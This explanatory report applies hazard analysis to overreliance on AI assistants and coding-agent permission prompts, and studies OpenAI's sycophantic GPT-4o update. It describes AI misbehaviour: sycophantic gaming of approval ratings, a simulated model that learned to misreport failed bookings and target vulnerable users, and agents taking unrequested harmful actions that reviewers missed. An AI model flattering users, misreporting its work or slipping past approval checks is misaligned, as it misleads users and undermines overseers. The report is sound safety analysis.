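| Parameter | Guide word | Deviation | User's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the answer | Part of | Answer omits an exception in the contract | Assumed |
| Citation | Other than | Link opens the wrong contract | Assumed |
| Permission prompts | More | Prompts appear faster than anyone can read them | Overreliance likely |
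| Check of the answer | No | User copies the answer unread | Overreliance revealed |
| Check of the answer | Other than | User asks the assistant if it is sure and does not open the contract | Overreliance revealed |
| Decision on an action | Part of | User reads the command but not the list of files | Overreliance revealed |
| Decision on an action | As well as | User clicks "always allow" and so approves later actions unseen | Overreliance revealed |
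| Decision on an action | Late | User reads the command after it has run | Overreliance revealed |

The HAZOP guide word "as well as" helps analysts identify the risk in the "always allow" button, which they would probably list only as a convenience in an FMEA. The guide word "other than" helps them identify a false check that appeared in an experiment with chat users.

Neither table covers actions that are harmless individually but harmful in sequence. The assistant might ask to save one supplier's confidential prices in a shared folder, and half an hour later ask to give a rival supplier access to that folder. Each request looks reasonable alone. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information a user needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A worksheet row that describes a single prompt may also lack this information. An STPA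 can include earlier actions in the context of an unsafe approval.

### When a better model leads to less checking

The number of errors a user misses depends on the error rate e, the share c of answers the user checks, and the chance d that a check catches an error.

Unnoticed errors per 1,000 answers = 1,000 × e × (1 − c × d)

Suppose that 10% of 1,000 answers contain an error, staff check 80% of the answers, and a check catches three errors in four. Staff then catch 60 of the 100 errors, and 40 go unnoticed. The table shows what could happen after the vendor improves the model. All the values are illustrative.

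| Situation | e | c | d | Unnoticed errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 40 |
| Half the errors, same checking | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Half the errors, little checking | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 42.5 |
| Half the errors, no checking | 0.05 | 0 | – | 50 |

If staff notice that the assistant is usually right and check only 20% of its answers, the firm ends up slightly worse off than before. The improvement disappears once checking falls below about 27%. A large enough improvement in the model would outweigh any drop in checking. If the error rate fell below 4%, fewer than 40 errors would go unnoticed even if staff checked no answers.

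The formula assumes that users check wrong answers as often as right ones. Staff who can tell which answers look suspicious will do better than it predicts. Staff may do worse if the remaining errors are harder to spot. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for product teams, warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. With half the errors and the original amount of checking, a fall in d from 0.75 to 0.5 would leave 30 errors unnoticed instead of 20.

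In an FMEA, the detection score represents the share of errors that escape, 1 − c × d, which here rises from 40% to 85%. A team that updates the worksheet after the upgrade will probably lower the occurrence score, because the vendor has announced a lower error rate, and leave the detection score unchanged, because the link to the contract still works. The first row of the worksheet might go from 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 to 6 × 4 × 4 = 96, which is below a cut-off of 100. The team would then stop treating wrong answers as a priority even though unnoticed errors had increased.

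Revising the detection score is better but can overstate the change. If the team raised it to 8, the RPN would rise by 60%, from 120 to 192 (6 × 4 × 8), although unnoticed errors have risen by only about 6%. The team would learn more by recording the three measured rates next to the scores and measuring them again after each change to the model.

### Planted errors in a chat assistant

Much as other researchers had given physicians wrong advice on purpose, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them 15 minutes for each exercise:

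- **Ranking.** Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert or on the moon, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant gave a wrong ranking and persuasive reasons for it.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The researchers had prepared 11 errors for the assistant to include.
- **Travel.** Participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 possible errors such as false admission prices. They could check the facts with a search engine.

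If a participant questioned an error, the assistant defended it. Participants ranked the items significantly worse with the assistant than without it, so at least some of them gave up better judgements of their own. In the other two exercises, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the final text.

They also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, then used software to find sequences that went with high or low overreliance:

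| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Five or six copies a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three copies a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Starting the exercise | No clear pattern | Reads the instructions or article first |
| Consulting the assistant | Goes back to it for each item | Reads its answer, then completes the ranking alone |
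| Editing | Scrolls quickly and pastes long blocks | Changes particular words and sentences |
| Doubting an answer | Pauses, asks a follow-up question, then accepts the answer | No clear pattern |

The behaviour in the last row is easy to mistake for careful checking. Nine people did this during the ranking exercise. One participant wrote of discussing a disagreement with the assistant that "it convinced me". A firm that counted follow-up questions as checks would record a high value of c, but these questions are unlikely to catch an error if the assistant keeps defending its wrong answer. Opening the contract would be a much better check than asking the assistant about it.

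The results are correlations. The researchers told participants to use the assistant and set time limits that made it hard to finish without help, so some of the copying may have been a sensible way to save time. Nothing important depended on the answers. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors. A more serious limitation for hazard analysis is that each person took part for about an hour and a half, so the study shows how people differ in a single session but not how one person's checking changes over months.

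### How often users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide better evidence about repeated checks because they may ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

As with the pump alerts, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of overreliance, because most of the requests may be harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the order of the work or the choice of tools. The two rates therefore don't measure attention directly.

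In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project in a test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. An automatic reviewer judged the same commands.

| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
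| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Automatic reviewer | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

A detection score that assumed a careful reader would have been badly wrong for this prompt from the start, and would have become worse within a single session. The test favored the automatic reviewer in some respects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may already have clicked faster than the others, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic sells the product, so an independent repeat with programmers working on their own projects would be more convincing. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

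Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allow anything that starts with "python". Such a rule permits almost any action, even though it looks narrow, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. If an employer requires programmers to review commands, they can use a rule like this to get around the requirement.

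New users approved all of an agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%, according to a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 and a professional forum reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Another copy of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes the caution that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. Interrupting could be more effective oversight than approving each step, but the counts do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

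*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31; some involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run a short setup script, but the command didn't show what the script contained. Because the sample includes only problems, it can't show how risky automatic approval is per session. It does support the worksheet row on prompts that show a command without its effects.

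Users may also click "approve" for different reasons. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue or a deadline, and a vendor that treats it as a preference could remove a safeguard that users would want when they are less tired or rushed.

### Making users stop and think

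Designers can add friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes mistakes harder to make. Some forms, called cognitive forcing functions, make users think before accepting an AI suggestion. For example, an interface might delay its answer or ask the user to commit to one first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that these techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. In a research review, Liu and colleagues warn that the techniques also add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

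Permission prompts are a form of friction, so the tests with coding agents show what can happen when people face the same obstacle repeatedly. Older research on computer security had similar results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites studies in which few users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and people accepted consent notices that resembled familiar ones. Other research found that a warning's effect depended strongly on its design. An extra click that always looks the same probably has little effect after the first week.

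The formula for unnoticed errors can help designers judge when friction is worthwhile. If friction raised checking from 20% to 80% for the improved model, which has an error rate of 5%, unnoticed errors would fall from 42.5 to 20 per 1,000 answers, and staff would make 600 more checks. At two minutes a check, that is 20 hours of work to catch 22.5 more errors, or about 53 minutes for each. That time is well spent if a typical error would lose the firm a contract, but not if it is a misspelt name.

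Selective friction can catch more errors with the same number of checks. Suppose the assistant could flag 200 of the 1,000 answers, and these contained half of the 50 errors. Staff who checked only the flagged answers would catch about 19 errors, compared with between seven and eight if they checked 200 answers at random. But this depends on the assistant identifying which of its answers are doubtful, and Liu and colleagues note that models are poor at estimating their uncertainty. Unflagged answers could also come to look safe to staff, as the absence of an alert did to physicians.

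Liu and colleagues suggest that the user's behaviour should trigger friction. If someone pastes several passages in quick succession, for example, the program could highlight the names and numbers to check. They have not tested this, and people might learn to avoid the trigger by pasting larger blocks less often. A pause alone is probably not enough, because in their data the participants who hesitated before questioning the assistant still accepted its errors. Friction needs to lead the user to evidence from outside the conversation.

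Designers can use fewer approval prompts and put more information in those that remain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, the least informative format. It cites an Anthropic figure that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, reduced prompts by 84%. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can undo an action. In the purchasing office, the assistant could draft an email without asking, then show the recipient and attachments before sending it.

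Some agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes a related safeguard, where the agent shows how it has divided up the goal and waits for confirmation. A user can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood the request, which is difficult to do from a series of commands. But steps in an approved plan can still be unsafe, and the agent may depart from the plan when a step fails.

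### Automatic approval as delegation

Given the poor results of manual review, a user who turns on automatic approval may be acting sensibly. People often delegate to colleagues and machines without checking every step. By definition, such delegation is overreliance only if the system isn't good enough to justify it. Whether it is justified depends mainly on what replaces the user's check, what the agent can access, and whether someone can undo its actions.

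Users may think of two arrangements as the same even when they differ on these conditions. Approving everything can be reasonable in a sandbox with copies of the files, because a mistake does little harm. Bypassing permissions is much harder to defend on a computer that holds the only copy of the firm's contracts, because nothing replaces the user's check and the time saved does not make the agent more reliable.

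Claude Code's "auto mode" falls between these extremes. A separate model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. In the experiment, this reviewer did far better than the testers. The inattentive testers blocked only six commands that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Sessions from ordinary use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks, and a model graded the severity of the harm.

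When Anthropic tested automatic review on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an independent benchmark in which cases were also missed when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

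The user knows best what the request meant, so it makes sense for software to screen routine commands and ask the user about unclear intentions and irreversible steps. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks each action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people keep this up for long, but a specialist who makes one important change a week may well be an exception.

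Delegation also requires a decision by the user. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode unless the user had set another default. This is probably safer than leaving people to click through prompts, but a programmer who never noticed the change has not delegated anything, because the vendor made the choice. The purchasing firm should therefore treat a change of default as a change to its system and revise the rows on approval, even if every button looks the same.

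An attacker may exploit whichever form of oversight the firm chooses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research on anticipating attacks designed to tire reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries. Human approval and automatic review both need tests in which someone tries to get past them.

### Microsoft's framework and the INCOSE matrix

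A product team that doesn't know STPA could still find overreliance by using a checklist that names it. Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025) wrote one for Microsoft, *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*. It directs teams to consider which mistakes the AI makes, how easily users can spot them, what happens if users accept them, and which users are most at risk, including people who are new to a job or know little about AI. To make the risk concrete, the team imagines a news headline about a customer who relied on the product too much.

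The framework then sets three goals for the interface: help users understand what the system can and can't do, signal when they should verify an answer, and make verification easy. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from obstacles they had observed in several studies. In the worksheet for the purchasing assistant, the disclaimer serves the first goal and the citation serves the third, but no component signals when users should verify an answer.

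The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) published a risk matrix for a similar kind of product. In *Risk Analysis and Mitigation of Human Interface with Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giang and Simske (2024) multiply a risk's probability by its average impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They then estimate both again with countermeasures in place.

| Risk | Score before | Score after |
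|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 16 | 6 |
| Security and privacy | 12 | 4 |
| Lack of transparency and reliability | 10 | 6 |

The matrix has no row for overreliance, although the paper's title refers to the human interface. The closest row, on transparency, is about users lacking trust in AI. One of its countermeasures is to keep a human in the loop, which treats the user as a safeguard without considering that they might stop checking. Another is to explain the system's output. Microsoft warns that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. Explanations and citations could therefore lower a score in the matrix while making overreliance worse.

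Adding a fourth row would not fully solve the problem, because the matrix measures impact on a project's cost, schedule and performance. Staff who accept every answer don't delay the project, and may make it look more efficient. If a team gave overreliance a probability of 4 but an average impact of 1, overreliance would score 4 and rank last. The matrix would need a separate scale for harm to users and to the people their decisions affect. The lower scores after mitigation are Giang and Simske's own estimates. Microsoft, by contrast, tells teams to test their countermeasures with users because many can backfire.

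The omission is not unusual. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, compared public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies with the 24 risks in the MIT repository. Five risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, and fraud, made up more than half of those the companies acknowledged. Overreliance was not one of the five. Companies may manage risks they don't mention in public, but a team that starts from a typical corporate list could easily end up with rows like those in the INCOSE matrix.

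Microsoft's framework also has a gap, because it relies largely on usability tests of accuracy, time and satisfaction and has no step for repeating them after users have had months to get used to the product. The purchasing firm could fill this gap by planting a few harmless errors in the assistant's answers during the first month and again after six months. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for "reliance drills" to monitor dependence on AI. The share of planted errors that staff catch is a direct estimate of c × d, the quantity that the detection score leaves fixed. Staff should know that drills take place but not when, and the firm would have to vary the errors so that staff don't learn to recognize the drills without checking for mistakes.

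## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot makers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are easy to collect and record whether a user liked an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with an added training signal based on these ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

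Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with users, flatters them or avoids correcting them, even when a correction would help them more.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It later published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users were complaining by the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, which suggests the problem began before this release.

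Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. No release test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

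OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a less forgiving account from the *New York Times*, in which an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic and managers overrode the warning because engagement took priority. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from a team other than the testers, but they imply quite different things about how much the company knew.

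### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The 29 April account blames too much focus on short-term feedback and presents this as the cause. Three days later, OpenAI was more cautious:

| Statement in the 2 May account | Status |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Fact |
| Evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and none tracked sycophancy | Fact |
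| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | Belief |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Changes to memory and fresher data also contributed | Early assessment |
| ChatGPT's memory of a user makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI knows its own release process, so its account of the tests is good evidence. Its explanation of the cause is less well supported. OpenAI could test it directly by retraining the model without the new signal and comparing the two versions, but neither account includes such a comparison or any measurements of sycophancy.

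### From a rating to a reward

OpenAI's suspicion describes a loop with four steps:

1. A user rates an answer, often before finding out whether the advice works.
2. OpenAI converts the ratings into a reward signal and combines it with others, such as signals for correctness and safety.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If agreeable answers earn better ratings on average, the model becomes more agreeable.
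4. Users respond to the changed model with new ratings, return visits or complaints, which influence the next update.

A small example shows how an extra signal could tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

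Candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher until w reaches one-third. At w = 0.2 it leads by 0.74 to 0.66, but at w = 0.4 it trails by 0.68 to 0.72. These values are invented, but they illustrate how training can reverse direction even though every signal still measures what it did before.

Sycophancy is a form of gaming by an optimised system. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving their answers. Unlike a driver who nudges the steering wheel to satisfy an attention monitor, a model can do this without knowing what the measure is for or intending to game it. Training treats approval as a sign of usefulness and reinforces whatever increases it, even if the answers are no more useful.

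The loop also explains why the A/B tests were falsely reassuring. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so the tests could not independently check the training.

User complaints broke the loop in April 2025, but users can also reinforce it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, then restored the old model for paying subscribers after a strong backlash. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. These users were defending the model as it was after the April rollback, so their attachment is weak evidence about the withdrawn version. Lawsuits also blame GPT-4o for several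 deaths, but those claims are unproven, and the April version was in use for only a few days.

### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of user ratings, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already done so in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models simulated users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

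| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning an error that the user could not see | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

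The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, but treated everyone else appropriately.

Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the training, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. A company that relied on average scores could therefore release such a model with confidence. Countermeasures could also backfire. When a second model filtered out problematic conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips.

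Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed the settings so that harmful behavior would earn approval. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how often real people give them. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. Still, OpenAI could have identified the hazard before the GPT-4o update, because the paper appeared about five months earlier and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

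### Do people prefer flattery?

The loop depends on people giving better ratings to agreeable answers. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with an AI model. Those who used a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a non-sycophantic one, but they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

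Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create four versions. The "objective" version put accuracy first, the baseline had no special instructions, and two others were sycophantic to different degrees. Benchmarks confirmed that the versions behaved differently:

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate when a user pushed back |
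|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or improve emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, whose ratings did not differ significantly. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly across the four versions. The accuracy figures come from scripted challenges, so participants may have seen few outright errors. But a developer who had only the ratings would have no reason to prefer the baseline to the strongly sycophantic version, and some reason to reject the objective version, which was the most accurate.

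*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a more reassuring pattern. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because its advice was informative. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices were about as far apart as with no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

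These results are compatible if people dislike a candid assistant but gain little from more flattery than current models already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level users like best. Ratings would then push a candid model towards agreement only up to that level. That would limit the loop for the average user, though not necessarily for a vulnerable minority like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The kind of decision may matter too, since few people care as much about being right about a portfolio as about being right in a quarrel with their partner.

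The April update seems to have flattered users more than many of them liked, even though the A/B tests were favourable. A plausible reason is that praise is pleasant at first but irritating after several days. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Other sources of sycophancy

Ratings may matter less than the loop suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after training on preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

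This is good evidence that removing user ratings would leave much of the sycophancy in place. It is weaker evidence about why the GPT-4o update was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version. Yang and colleagues also studied small models, and their preference data did not come from a live product like ChatGPT. However, OpenAI also trains on example answers in its updates, so these may have contributed to the change.

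*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated inappropriate agreement from agreement that the user's claim warranted. In three datasets of human choices between answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

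The averages hide a large difference between datasets, though. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT are more like Chatbot Arena votes, so they may be a particularly poor guide when someone asks who was right in an argument.

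Personalisation had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory but does not show that memory contributed to the April update's sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
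- Release tests include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight, and some updates go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to offer more personalisation. The tests for sycophancy are the more promising remedy because they measure something other than approval. Long-term satisfaction may capture annoyance with flattery, but people can be satisfied with a tool that harms them, like the Turkish students who learned less with GPT Base. Personalisation might help a user who chooses a blunter assistant, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result is a reason to test what happens when the model also knows the user's views.

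Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives sycophantic answers less than a third as often as earlier models. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. But a smaller model in the GPT-5 series, which Naveed and Fain used as their baseline, still agreed with users' views 72% of the time.

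### FMEA and STPA of the feedback button

No hazard analysis from before the release is publicly known. The following analyses therefore have the benefit of hindsight.

An FMEA team would probably define the button's function as "record the user's rating". It could then fail in three ways: the click might not register, the software might attach the rating to the wrong answer, or the user might press the wrong thumb. Engineers can test for all of these, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that any of them happened. As with the mathematics tutor, a broader function, such as "tell developers whether the answer helped", would let the team add the failure mode "user approves of an unhelpful answer". It should have a detection score near 10, the hardest to detect, because users in the A/B tests would make the same mistake.

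In an STPA, OpenAI's developers are controllers. Their control actions include setting the weights of the reward signals and releasing an update, and ratings are part of their feedback. One unsafe control action is that they release an update that validates harmful beliefs. The analyst then looks for reasons, and two of the four scenario classes applied to the 737 MAX fit well:

- **The feedback does not adequately show the situation.** Developers see that approval has risen and infer that the model has become more useful.
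- **The feedback is correct, but the controller still acts unsafely.** Testers notice that something is off, but the developers trust the ratings more.

Preventing the first scenario requires a separate measure of sycophancy, and preventing the second requires giving testers' concerns the power to stop a launch. OpenAI adopted both after the rollback. As with attention monitoring, STPA leads to these requirements more directly than FMEA does, but someone would still have had to question whether a model's popularity meant it was better. STPA also has no step for analyzing how users and the model change each other over many updates.

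### DECAI and the changing user

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, proposed a model that includes such a step. Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI) borrows its parts from control theory, which engineers use to design devices such as thermostats:

| Part | Role in DECAI | In ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
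| Controller | AI system | GPT-4o |
| Process | User | Person asking for advice |
| Actuator | Interface that presents the output | Chat window |
| Sensor | Interface that collects input | Text box and rating buttons |

Interface features shape what passes in both directions through their affordances, the actions they make easier or harder. DECAI grades affordances by strength, from demanding an action through encouraging, requesting, allowing and discouraging it to refusing it. The next output depends on the last one and on what the sensor collected:

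O(t + 1) = f(O(t), α × I(t))

Here O is the AI's output, I is the user's input as the interface records it, and α is how strongly that input affects later output. If OpenAI's suspicion is right, the extra reward signal in effect raised α for ratings.

An analyst works through five stages: the user's condition, the interface features and their affordances, the effect on the user, how that effect changes over time, and how often each part of the loop updates. In their conversational case study, Ibrahim and colleagues consider someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice but knows little about medicine or language models. The features they list include humanlike cues such as typing indicators, poor disclosure that the user is talking to a language model, and no way to edit a sent message.

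Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's humanlike cues could lead a person to reveal sensitive information and to accept a wrong answer with the trust they would give a human. Over time, familiarity might make the chatbot seem more mechanical, or its language might strengthen the impression that it is a person. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test these hypotheses, but propose them for experiments and long-term studies.

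The case study's stages are easy to apply to rating buttons and sycophancy, though it covers neither. A thumbs-up button under an answer encourages an immediate verdict and does little to help a user report, three weeks later, that the advice ended a friendship. A designer could ask users about some conversations again after a delay. In the fourth stage, the analyst would consider whether people who receive constant agreement start bringing the chatbot questions on which they mainly want support, and whether they then reward agreement even more.

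The fifth stage separates a slow loop from a fast one. In the slow loop, ratings took weeks or months to change the model, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In the fast loop, memory can change the answers one person receives by the next conversation. A test before each release would examine the slow loop but could miss the fast one, unless the testers used accounts with a long history.

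DECAI models one person and one AI system, but ChatGPT is trained on ratings from many people, all of whom use the same model. Someone who never rates an answer therefore still receives answers shaped by other people's approval. An analyst could draw a diagram with several groups of users around the same model, each with its own circumstances and rating habits. For the therapy setting in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the diagram would need a separate block for the 2% of users whose approval led to harm.

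## Loss of user agency in long-term chatbot use

Williams and colleagues had to simulate users to study how a chatbot might harm a vulnerable minority, but a company that runs a chatbot can examine real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find out how often it might distort what people believe, value or do. The study comes closer than most to measuring a loss of user agency.

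### Potential and actualised disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead this person to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might press them to put economic needs above the environment when, on reflection, they would not. Or it might draft a public comment that does not express their position, which they submit in a hurry.

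This definition concerns outcomes, whereas user agency is a capacity. The person who submitted the comment can still write their own next time. Losing a skill also doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. For example, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. The study therefore measures episodes that could gradually reduce agency. Sharma and colleagues expect such episodes to compound, but they examined each conversation separately, so they could not test this.

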